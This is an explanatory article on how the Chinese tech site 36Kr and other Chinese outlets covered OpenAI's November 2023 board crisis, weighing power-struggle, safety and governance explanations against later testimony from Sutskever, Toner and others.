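# 36Kr's coverage of OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis and of Western AI safety debates

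## What 36Kr is and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023

36Kr (36氪) is a technology and business news site in Beijing. It publishes its own reporting on start-ups, investors and large technology companies, as well as articles from other Chinese outlets. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days Altman was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had remained were leaving the board. 36Kr's coverage of the episode included articles by many authors, only some of whom worked for the site.

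### History, readers and income

Liu Chengcheng, who had written a blog about apps and gadgets as an engineering student in Beijing, launched 36Kr in December 2010. The name refers to krypton, the element with atomic number 36, and Liu is a fan of Superman, who comes from the planet Krypton. The site specialised in covering little-known Chinese startups, and it says its January 2013 article on ByteDance, later the owner of TikTok, was the first by any outlet. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 8 November 2019.

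36Kr's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, filed with American regulators in April 2026, is the fullest account of the business. Revenue in 2025 was 227.9 million yuan (about US$32.6 million), slightly less than in 2024 and a third less than the 340.2 million yuan of 2023. The company still made a profit of 11.4 million yuan, after a loss of 140.8 million the year before. Advertising brought in 78.8% of revenue. The rest came from marketing work, events, consulting and subscriptions, which 36Kr sells mainly to investment firms.

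For the first half of 2026, 36Kr (2026) reported revenue of 124.6 million yuan, a third more than a year earlier, of which 103.5 million came from advertising. The company attributes the advertising growth to "surging demand from the AI sector". Its company page lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Google, which all build AI models, among its corporate clients. The site therefore earns money from an industry it covers, as is common in the trade press. However, the surge in AI advertising came more than two years after the OpenAI crisis, and the accounts do not link any advertiser to any article.

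36Kr describes its users as mainly entrepreneurs, investors and other people in the "New Economy", its term for businesses built on new technology or new business models. It had 36.5 million followers at the end of June 2026. That total combines its accounts on WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and other platforms, so someone who follows three of them is counted three times.

### How an article reaches the site

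36Kr published 165,452 items in 2025, or about 450 a day. Its in-house content team had 98 people, including 42 writers. To produce everything themselves, those writers would each have had to write almost eleven items every day of the year. Many items are presumably news flashes of a few lines, but a large share must still have come from outside. The company works with more than 2,262 outside providers: media outlets, research institutions and well-known individual commentators. In 2023, the year of the crisis, it published over 128,000 items.

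36Kr's own writers pick the subjects of staff articles, research them and write drafts, which editors then revise. Some of these articles appear under names that look like separate publications, such as 智能涌现 ("The Emergence of Intelligence"), which is 36Kr's own WeChat account for AI.

36Kr republishes articles by other outlets and accounts under their names. One of these is Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese outlet that covers AI. 36Kr's agreements with its providers let it select, review and edit their articles, and the company says it names the source of all such material. If a Xinzhiyuan article mocks OpenAI's directors, the mockery is Xinzhiyuan's, but 36Kr's editors chose to run the article and may have changed its wording. Readers could check for changes only by comparing it with the original.

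The account 36氪的朋友们 ("Friends of 36Kr") is easier to misread, because the site's name is part of the byline. On 7 March 2016 it published *发现属于你的商业秘密* (Maples, 2016), an essay on how founders find business ideas that others have missed. Mike Maples, a partner at the American investment fund Floodgate, had written it for a blog, and Dai Mi, the founding partner of a Chinese investment firm, translated it. An editor's note at the top explained this, but a citation that gave only the account name would have attributed an American investor's opinion to 36Kr. One article from 2016 does not show how editors used the account seven years later, so readers have to check the note on each article to see who wrote it.

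36Kr's English edition carries translations of articles from its Chinese site, and an associated company runs KrASIA in Singapore and a Japanese site. KrASIA's *Hong Kong biotech enters its second act with a licensing supercycle*, for example, lists its author only as "36Kr English". When an article is translated or republished, the original author is still the one to name.

All of this material goes through the same checks. An automatic filter first compares each item with a list of keywords that 36Kr updates to match current Chinese regulations. More than one editor then reviews each article, whether it comes from staff or outside writers, and the company occasionally brings in consultants who know the regulatory environment. The company says its editors oversee both the quality of an article and the opinions in it.

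"36Kr's view" is therefore a phrase to use sparingly. A staff article is the best evidence of what the newsroom thought, though it may reflect only one reporter's view. A single republished article is weak evidence, since editors let through hundreds of items a day. Many republished articles that all took the same line would be some evidence of what the editors liked to print or expected their readers to click on.

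### Chinese rules on online news

The main rules are the *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), available in Chinese and English from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology law. They define "news information" as reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and similar public affairs, and on sudden social incidents. Anyone who offers such material to the public online needs a licence from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, or one of its local offices. Article 5 covers reprinting and running a platform as well as original reporting.

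The conditions are hard for a private company to meet. Article 6 limits newsgathering licences to news organisations, companies they control, and bodies under a news or propaganda department. Article 8 bars private capital from newsgathering. Under Article 15, a site that reprints news may take it only from central news organisations and others on a list set by the state, and it must name the source, the original author and the original title.

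It is unclear whether the 2017 rules apply to 36Kr. The company tells its investors that regulators "may" regard its content as news information and that it may therefore need a licence. It has no licence and is not eligible to apply for one, because in practice a private company must first take on a state-owned shareholder. It also reports that it has received no warning or material penalty for operating without one. This is a company's disclosure of a legal risk, not a ruling that the rules apply. An article about a boardroom dispute at an American company might count as reporting on the economy, or as business information outside the rules' definition of news information.

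If a regulator classed such articles as news, 36Kr's reporters could not lawfully gather the news, and its editors could reprint it only from approved organisations. The fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan would be minor for a company of this size. An order to stop publishing would be more serious, and 36Kr notes that the regulator has suspended other companies' content for lack of a licence.

36Kr treats the general limits on online content as binding. They prohibit, among other things, material that harms China's "national dignity" or that the authorities consider "socially destabilizing". The keyword filter and the editors' checks exist to enforce such limits. When a subject is missing from the site, a reader therefore cannot tell whether nobody wrote about it or an editor removed it. The limits and checks are not evidence that anyone censored an article about OpenAI.

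### OpenAI's board and the terms of the debate

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it reorganised to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board remained in charge of the whole organisation. At the start of November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University.

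The board could dismiss the chief executive and, under OpenAI's charter, halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes an interview less than two months before the crisis in which the journalist asked Toner about the power to halt this work. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, who answer to shareholders wanting a return on their money, OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission. Investors had no vote on who the directors were.

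Superalignment (超级对齐), a term used in the coverage, was a project that OpenAI started in the summer of 2023 to find ways of keeping AI systems smarter than people in line with human intentions. Sutskever was one of its two leaders. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2023) quoted a blog post from that summer in which Sutskever wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

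Effective altruism (有效利他主义) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes the risk of an AI catastrophe. Effective accelerationism (有效加速主义) is a looser, largely online movement whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most restraints on it.

The Chinese label for the crisis was *gongdou* (宫斗), "palace intrigue", a word that calls to mind television dramas about scheming at the imperial court. English translations often use "power struggle", which loses that association.

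### 17 to 22 November 2023

Beijing was sixteen hours ahead of San Francisco that month, so Chinese articles date a Friday afternoon event in California to Saturday. The dates below are in California time unless marked otherwise.

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Altman was talking to a group of artists about AI in an Oakland warehouse when Sutskever texted him to call a video meeting for noon the next day. These details come from 世昕 (2023), a timeline of "72 hours of *gongdou*" written for the Chinese outlet Ciwei Gongshe (刺猬公社). At the meeting on 17 November (4 a.m. on the 18th, Beijing time), Sutskever told Altman that the board had removed him. 世昕 gives the vote as four to two but also says Brockman was absent from the meeting, so the figure may just reflect who was on which side.

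That afternoon OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work, and they no longer had confidence in him as leader. They gave no example of what he had failed to tell them, which left room for competing explanations of the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as chair but stay on as president. He resigned later that day, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported that three more people left that Friday, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

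By Saturday the press had turned to Sutskever, and *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) placed him at the centre of the upheaval. During her short time in charge, Murati pushed for Altman and Brockman to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming site Twitch.

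Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman a job. In *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?*, an article in the Chinese edition of Fortune, Confino (2023) reported that Altman was joining Microsoft to build a strong competitor to OpenAI, but that his return still looked possible. Investors and staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a deal to let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of US$86 billion, which Altman's departure put in doubt.

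On Monday 20 November, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned (Fortune, 2023). The letter accused the directors of jeopardising the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal on Friday, also signed. He wrote on Monday that he regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". The number of signatures kept rising, and by the end of the week Deutsche Welle reported that nearly all of the almost 700 employees had signed.

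Late on Tuesday 21 November (Wednesday the 22nd in Beijing), OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Shear had held the job for two days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. *OpenAI’s Ilya Sutskever Is Concerned that AI Could Get Out of Control*, a newsletter article, describes both careers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board. The new board was official by 30 November, and *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* (Laird, 2023) reported that Microsoft, which had no place on the old board, would also get a non-voting seat.

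## How 36Kr reported the firing and return as they happened

Seventeen searches found no articles that 36Kr ran in November or December 2023. The site almost certainly covered the crisis, since OpenAI was the biggest story in its field, and the articles are probably hard to find with a search engine. Without them, this section can't describe what 36Kr gave as the cause of the firing, which Western reports it relied on, or how it portrayed Altman, Sutskever and the outside directors.

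Articles that other Chinese outlets published in the same ten days are easier to find, and they show which accounts were circulating. 36Kr republishes a lot of other outlets' work, but there is no evidence that it ran any of the 2023 articles described below. Global Times and China Daily published theirs in English, largely for readers abroad, so those articles are a weaker guide to what 36Kr's audience was reading.

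### The first morning

The technology site PConline reported the news at 8:15 a.m. on 18 November, Beijing time, a little over four hours after the video meeting. In *突发!ChatGPT创始人Sam Altman被开除公司(附OpenAI人事调整声明原文)*, Asgardia (2023) wrote that Altman was fired because an internal investigation (内部调查) had found him dishonest (不诚实) towards the board. Both terms are stronger than OpenAI's English wording. OpenAI had referred to a "deliberative review process", which could mean only that directors talked among themselves, and had said Altman was not "consistently candid", which could mean that he left things out without lying.

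Asgardia then translated the board's statement quite closely, so a careful reader had both versions on one page. The article identified Sutskever and the three outside directors by their jobs. It portrayed Altman as a great success who had won ChatGPT 100 million users, helped raise billions of dollars and, in many people's eyes, become a leader of the AI revolution. It was still unclear why a board would dismiss such a person for dishonesty, or what he was said to have been dishonest about. Within days Chinese publications were offering two explanations, a power struggle and a dispute over safety, often in the same article.

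### Gongdou as a way of telling the story

The 72-hour timeline that 世昕 wrote for Ciwei Gongshe reads like a palace drama, in which consorts and ministers scheme for position and the viewer wants to know who will outlast whom. Altman is chatting with artists, a few hours after addressing a summit of chief executives, when a routine-looking text message arrives. Behind the message, 世昕 writes, the 刀斧手 were ready. In old Chinese historical novels, these are soldiers with swords and axes who hide until their master signals them to kill a guest. The next day's meeting is a "trial" (审判) before the other four directors. Brockman, who knew nothing about it, is "swept out of the door" (扫地出门).

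The imagery presents a victim and a gang of plotters before the reader knows what the dispute was about. Sutskever did call the meeting without disclosing its purpose, but directors planning to dismiss a chief executive have reason to keep quiet whatever their motive, so this is poor evidence of a grab for power.

The label had some basis, though. Employees threatened to leave, an investor offered them jobs, and most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats. IFNews (2023), a Chinese financial paper, wrote on 27 November that people disagreed about who had started "this farce" (闹剧) and why, but agreed that Microsoft was perhaps the biggest winner. The article's hero was Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whose response it praised as mature and shrewd. On the day of the firing, Nadella said that Microsoft had known nothing about it and promised to go on working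 with OpenAI.

The paper also explained what Microsoft had at stake. Microsoft had invested US$1 billion in 2019 and reportedly another US$10 billion in January 2023, held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models, and had put ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Its market value had risen by almost a trillion dollars that year, to about US$2.8 trillion, and swung by around US$100 billion during the crisis. Microsoft came out well despite having no seat on the board. Analysts had already called it the winner when it seemed about to hire Altman and most of OpenAI's staff, and IFNews agreed after Altman returned to OpenAI.

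The events also drew comparisons with film and television other than Chinese court dramas. In China Daily, Ip (2023), in *'OpenAI Odyssey' a tale of power and principles*, likened them to a TV series and called the board's loss of confidence the "ostensible reason" for the dismissal. Users of the Chinese social network Weibo joked that "Even Netflix couldn't write this", according to Global Times' *Chinese netizens let their imaginations run wild* (2023). Others wondered if David Fincher was making another film with Jesse Eisenberg, a reference to *The Social Network*, about the founding of Facebook.

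Similar language appeared on 36Kr ten months later. 36Kr's *OpenAI CTO离职* (2024), republished from the Chinese account 雷帝触网 (Leidi Chuwang) and dated 26 September 2024, covers Murati's decision to leave OpenAI. It describes the previous year's events as spectacular "infighting" (内斗), and its headline calls Altman a 孤家寡人. The phrase joins two terms that Chinese rulers once used for themselves, and it now means someone with no allies left. The article shows that 36Kr's editors were willing to publish such language about OpenAI, but a single article from outside the newsroom, written ten months after the events, cannot replace the missing coverage.

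### Safety against commercialization

According to the safety-versus-commercialization explanation, Altman was fired for pushing products faster than safety-minded colleagues accepted. The explanation appeared in Fortune's Chinese edition on 22 November, where the summary above Confino's article stated as fact that Sutskever and "allies" had been at odds with Altman for a year over the speed of commercialization. The body of the article was more careful, introducing the two men's relationship with "there are rumours that" (有传闻称) and noting that the board had still not explained how Altman had failed to be candid.

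The same evening, Global Times contrasted the two men through their work. Altman raised money and looked for business opportunities, while Sutskever led the engineers and was preoccupied with where the technology would lead. The article acknowledged that many of the reasons for the dismissal were unclear, but the only concern it attributed to Sutskever was mass unemployment. In the blog post that announced superalignment that summer, Sutskever had set out a different concern, that people could lose control of a powerful technology.

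In one joke quoted by Global Times, a Weibo user imagined that somebody had travelled back in time to arrange the board meeting, get rid of Altman, stop a crucial version of ChatGPT and buy humanity time to fight back. Global Times took this as a sign of concern about the "abuse" of AI, which suggests people misusing a tool, although the enemy in the joke is the AI itself. Other commenters called Altman's return a victory for commercialization and said that, if AI one day threatened humanity, people would remember this as the week when a few humans tried to slow it down and capitalists defeated them.

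Li Zonghui, of an AI law institute at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, thought the two sides were closer than this. Li told Global Times that safety-first research still needs a lot of money. That is a fair objection to any account in which Sutskever represents pure science and Altman represents business. But it doesn't address pace, because two people can agree that OpenAI needs revenue and still disagree about whether a particular product is ready.

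An unsigned Chinese account reposted on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, traced the conflict to the way OpenAI was set up. Donors, among them Elon Musk, had promised the nonprofit US$1 billion, but only a little over US$100 million arrived. Computing power and top researchers cost far more than that, which led to the reorganisation of 2019 and a for-profit subsidiary. Citing media reports, the article described how the subsidiary would share out its profits:

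- The first investors would get their money out.
- Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its US$13 billion.
- Once profits reached US$92 billion, Microsoft's share would fall to 49%, and other investors and employees would divide the rest.
- At US$150 billion, the investors' stakes would pass to the nonprofit free of charge.

The article contradicts itself about Microsoft's stake, first giving the company a 49% shareholding and then saying it had no equity in OpenAI. A share of profits fits both statements better. Under this arrangement, investors gained from fast growth up to a very high cap, yet Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the announcement. The article argues that Altman and Brockman were victims of a structure they had designed themselves. The structure explains how the directors could act and why investors were so angry, but a board with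 the same powers could have fired Altman for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Superalignment in a Chinese opinion column

Of these articles, *OpenAI“宫斗”凸显技术发展岔路口* (吕, 2023), an opinion column on the Chinese-language site Huanqiu dated 24 November, explains the safety worry most fully. It uses *gongdou* in its headline, then asks readers to look past it. 吕 (Lü Guiya), who worked for the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, argued that the dispute showed AI development reaching a fork in the road, with Sutskever representing caution and Altman representing commercial growth.

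吕 found three questions behind Sutskever's position. The first was whether AI would pass human intelligence gradually or in a sudden jump, and how people could control the process. The second was whether technical experts or society should decide that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The third was whether people would have any way to control it afterwards. A gradual change would leave time to notice and correct faults in each system before building a stronger one. 吕 suggested that Sutskever, a former student of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, might expect a jump.

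The column then described superalignment, OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and give it as much as possible of the work of keeping AI in line with human intentions. To supervise stronger systems, OpenAI hoped to develop "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems, so that supervision improves as the models do. 吕 wrote that the project's share of the company's computing power was 20% and that the project had produced no early results. Meanwhile, developers were already building products on OpenAI's models, including agents that carry out tasks and tools tailored to single industries. 吕 wrote that large numbers of such developers would make AI harder to keep safe and controllable.

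Parts of this came from Western sources without credit. 吕 warned that laboratories were building "digital brains" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, closely following the wording of the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter also quotes the principle that 吕 cites from the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017.

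The column gives little detail about the events themselves. 吕 cites what "many people think" about the clash between Sutskever and Altman. 吕 also notes that OpenAI's six directors had the power to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence, and speculates, without offering evidence, that they had split over whether that moment was near. The column does not name any of the outside directors or discuss their reasons.

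### The "doomsayers" article

The harshest treatment of the directors appeared in a state newspaper, but the mockery seems to have come from a news agency and the people it interviewed, not from Chinese journalists. China Daily's *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI's undoing* (2023), published on 22 November, is credited to "Agencies Via Xinhua". The Vietnamese site Tuoi Tre News had published *AI doomsayers blamed in OpenAI's undoing* (2023) a day earlier, with the same headline, almost the same opening, and a photograph from the French news agency AFP. China Daily's editors chose the article and wrote in an introductory note that the conflict "centered in part" on the safest way to build AI.

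The two openings differ slightly. Tuoi Tre News says Altman seemingly lost the job for going too fast and too far with "the risky technology", while China Daily says only "the technology". China Daily also omits Microsoft's home town, so an editor may just have been saving space.

The article describes the board as naive for thinking it could outmanoeuvre Altman, and reports that critics saw a start-up brought down by "the pearl-clutching of an incompetent board". It says that three directors "are thought" to have links to effective altruism, without saying who thinks so, and that critics consider the movement cut off from reality. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed "sci-fi mindsets" and the press for exaggerating tiny risks. The article quotes seven people by name, but none of the directors who dismissed Altman.

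Two of the seven thought the risks were real but drew a different lesson. Paul Barrett of New York University said that AI's designers were fallible and that others should not simply defer to them. Gary Marcus, an AI expert and frequent critic of the industry, argued that companies with such conflicted governance could not regulate themselves and that governments had to regulate them.

The article's own evidence also fits its headline poorly. The article supported the safety explanation only with widespread assumptions and a precedent: in 2021, senior staff had left to found the rival company Anthropic because they thought Altman was moving too recklessly. But it also reported that Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over a dispute about safety. Shear said that only a crazy person would have taken the job without the board's support for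 selling OpenAI's "awesome models".

This was the strongest public statement on the point that week, and it came from someone who had just dealt with the directors. But Shear also had an interest in calming the staff, and he was promising an investigation into the firing, which implies that its causes were not yet fully known. The article was soon out of date. One analyst told the agency that OpenAI was "pretty much done" unless it could stop the departures, but OpenAI announced Altman's return the day China Daily ran the article.

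### Lessons for China

Only Global Times asked directly what the crisis meant for China. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said China had seen no comparable controversy between preventing risk and speeding up development because the government had quickly issued AI regulations while companies rushed to explore what the technology could do. On this account, a company's directors have little reason to fight over the balance between risk and growth, since the state handles the risk. Li added that investment capital leads AI research in China, and that a non-governmental organisation could not lead it.

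Zhu also saw a difference in the market, with a few very powerful companies dominating AI in the United States and many closely matched ones competing in China. Trouble at any one Chinese company would therefore do less damage to the industry. This would do little to make the companies' models safer, though, and close competition can give each company a reason to release its products sooner. Both experts were explaining why a boardroom revolt like OpenAI's was unlikely in China, and neither addressed whether Sutskever's worry about supervising very capable systems also applied to Chinese models.

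## How later 36Kr articles retold the crisis, and what the testimony shows

In November 2023, reporters had little more than leaks and the board's short statement to explain why it had dismissed Altman. The people involved have since said much more, some of it under oath in the lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024. The defendants included Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). In 2026, 36Kr carried two retellings of the crisis, one relying on Microsoft's technology chief and the other on Brockman, so both gave the defendants' side.

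### Sutskever's departure and deposition

Searches found no 36Kr article on Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 or on the release of his deposition in November 2025. Other Chinese outlets covered both events and explained the conflict in opposite ways.

OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May and named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. In a message to the company, Altman called Sutskever "a dear friend" who was leaving for something personally meaningful. Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment project with Sutskever, also resigned, but much less amicably. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his public complaint that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

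In *Ilya leaves OpenAI insider exposure* (2024), the Chinese AI outlet Quantum Bit presented Leike's thirteen posts as the end of a "scientific faction" at OpenAI. It reported that the superalignment team had received less than its promised 20% of the company's computing power, and that employees who criticised OpenAI after leaving could lose their equity. The shortage of computing power and the limits on what former staff could say also appear in Hetzner's *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (2024), an article about Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded next.

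Leike's complaint supports the view that OpenAI put products ahead of safety research. It is weaker evidence about the firing, since Leike had no vote on the board. Sutskever gave a different reason for leaving when lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.

When the transcript came out, Sun (2025) wrote in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, on the Chinese business site TMTPost, that the crisis "wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." Sutskever's testimony partly supports this, as he called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. But the article overstated some things. It described the directors as seriously discussing a merger with Anthropic, while Sutskever said those talks lasted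 "extremely briefly". The ten hours in the title are also doubtful, because Sutskever's lawyer said during the session that Sutskever would not be available for more than seven.

### Xinzhiyuan's article on jealousy

On 22 February 2026, 36Kr republished an article by the AI outlet Xinzhiyuan that said Sutskever's jealousy of Pachocki caused the crisis. The article attributed this view to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

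36Kr's translated edition wrongly renders Altman's name as "Ultraman" because his surname in Chinese, 奥特曼, is also the Chinese name of the Japanese television superhero. The English headline of Quantum Bit's article has the same mistake. A search of these translations for "Altman" may therefore miss articles about him.

Scott was not in a good position to know why the directors acted. Microsoft had no board seat and learned of the firing only minutes before the public did, so anything he knew about their motives must have come from other people. Microsoft also had a lot at stake, as OpenAI's largest investor and as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, which the Indian news site Republic World reported was seeking US$150 billion in damages from the two companies together. If the firing came from one scientist's wounded pride, the board had no serious complaint about Altman, and Microsoft had been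 right to stand by him. Scott's explanation therefore calls for caution, though it may still be true.

Sutskever's deposition gives the claim of envy some support. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors, and part of it dealt with Pachocki. Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of "pitting Jakub against Ilya". When a lawyer asked what the lie was, he answered that Altman had told the two scientists "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". There was clearly friction over who would direct research. Sutskever blamed Altman for it, but an unsympathetic colleague could easily have seen it as envy.

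Jealousy explains much less about why the other directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted for the dismissal, since they had no research post to lose to Pachocki. It also doesn't explain why Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, so the idea could not have started with a quarrel that broke out shortly before the firing.

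### Brockman's account of the 72 hours

The article 36Kr carried on 23 April 2026 retold Brockman's podcast account of the 72 hours after the firing. Brockman had left OpenAI and returned with Altman, and he had strong reasons to tell the story in his own favour. Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. He testified as the first witness on 28 April, five days after the article.

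Brockman took part in the campaign to bring Altman back and is a good source on how it went. But he was not at the meeting where the directors fired Altman, and an account that starts after the firing leaves out the complaints that led to it. Some of those complaints were about Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had written a second, similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. At the time of the deposition, Sutskever's lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's lawyers.

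In the deposition, Sutskever also described a meeting during the same 72 hours at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his own answer was "definitely" no.

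He also said that Anthropic's leaders joined a call with the board that weekend about merging the two companies and taking over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. Toner has said that his version of the talks is untrue and that the talks had nothing to do with the rest of the events, according to *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds her highly credible. Toner and Sutskever were both on the call, and each is describing it from memory.

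### Three denials that safety was the cause

The safety-versus-commercialization explanation began with anonymous sources, whose accounts Mollman (2023) reported by the morning after the firing. OpenAI's managers contradicted them the same day. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

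Lightcap was not a director and was trying to calm employees who might leave. Still, the memo fits the board's statement, in which the board complained of Altman's lack of candour and did not give products or safety as a reason for dismissing him.

Emmett Shear wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was completely different, a denial China Daily reported that week. This is hard to reconcile with the story that the directors fired Altman to stop a particular product. They could still have fired him because they no longer trusted what he told them, including about safety.

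The most thorough denial came in March 2024, when OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into the firing. A committee of the new board had hired the firm, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the old board. The lawyers concluded that the cause was a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

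The words "pace of development" count directly against the safety-versus-commercialization explanation. But OpenAI commissioned the review and never published a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished a loss of trust from a worry about safety. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The lawyers had interviewed him, but he was not close enough to the investigation to judge its integrity.

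### Toner's account

Toner gave her fullest explanation on a podcast in May 2024, after leaving the board. She said Altman had withheld information from the directors for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, so they could not tell how well those processes were working.

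Only the last of these is plainly about safety. The investment fund raised a question about conflicts of interest. ChatGPT's release falls between the two. OpenAI released an important product without telling the people who could have stopped it, but its staff had expected a modest research preview and were surprised when it succeeded.

Toner gave the same explanation at trial. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported her testimony that the board's concerns were about "honesty and candor" and Altman's resistance to its oversight. She had an interest in saying this, since critics had spent two years calling the directors incompetent and a record of deception would justify what they did. But she could have used the safety-versus-commercialization explanation if she had wanted to present herself as the person who tried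 to slow down a reckless company.

The directors were also less united than that explanation suggests. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and supported it, at least at one point. Within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

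### What Sutskever wrote and how much he knew

Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He told the lawyers that this was his view at the time and that he thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, and kept it from Altman because he felt if Altman heard of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak.

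He had also waited until removing Altman seemed feasible, after several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". This is better evidence for the *gongdou* version than anything Chinese reporters had in 2023, because it shows a senior figure counting votes well in advance. It doesn't show that he wanted Altman's job, which the board gave to Murati.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition suggests a less organised effort. In it, he rejected the word "planning" and said he compiled the screenshots after either D'Angelo or the three outside directors together asked for them.

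Much of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever claimed in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Murati was also his source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever named several people in the memo whom the directors might want to question, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He told the lawyers that he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

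His financial interests conflict. He runs a competing laboratory, but he still holds a stake in OpenAI, worth about US$5 billion in November 2025 according to Republic World, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Testimony that damaged the company could therefore have cost him a lot of money.

The memo mainly complains about Altman's honesty and management, which counts against the idea that he and Sutskever simply disagreed about speed. Sutskever did worry about safety, but his concern was about Altman being in charge. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, quoted him as saying in 2023 that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Murati told staff that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker,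 describes the same judgement in Sutskever's memos, one of which begins its list of complaints with the word "Lying". Republic World reported that Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was not conducive to building AGI safely.

Someone could hold this view and still be content with how quickly OpenAI had released each of its products. By the time of the deposition, Sutskever had become more resigned about it. He said that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will probably be good at acquiring power, and that the choice will be like "choosing between different politicians".

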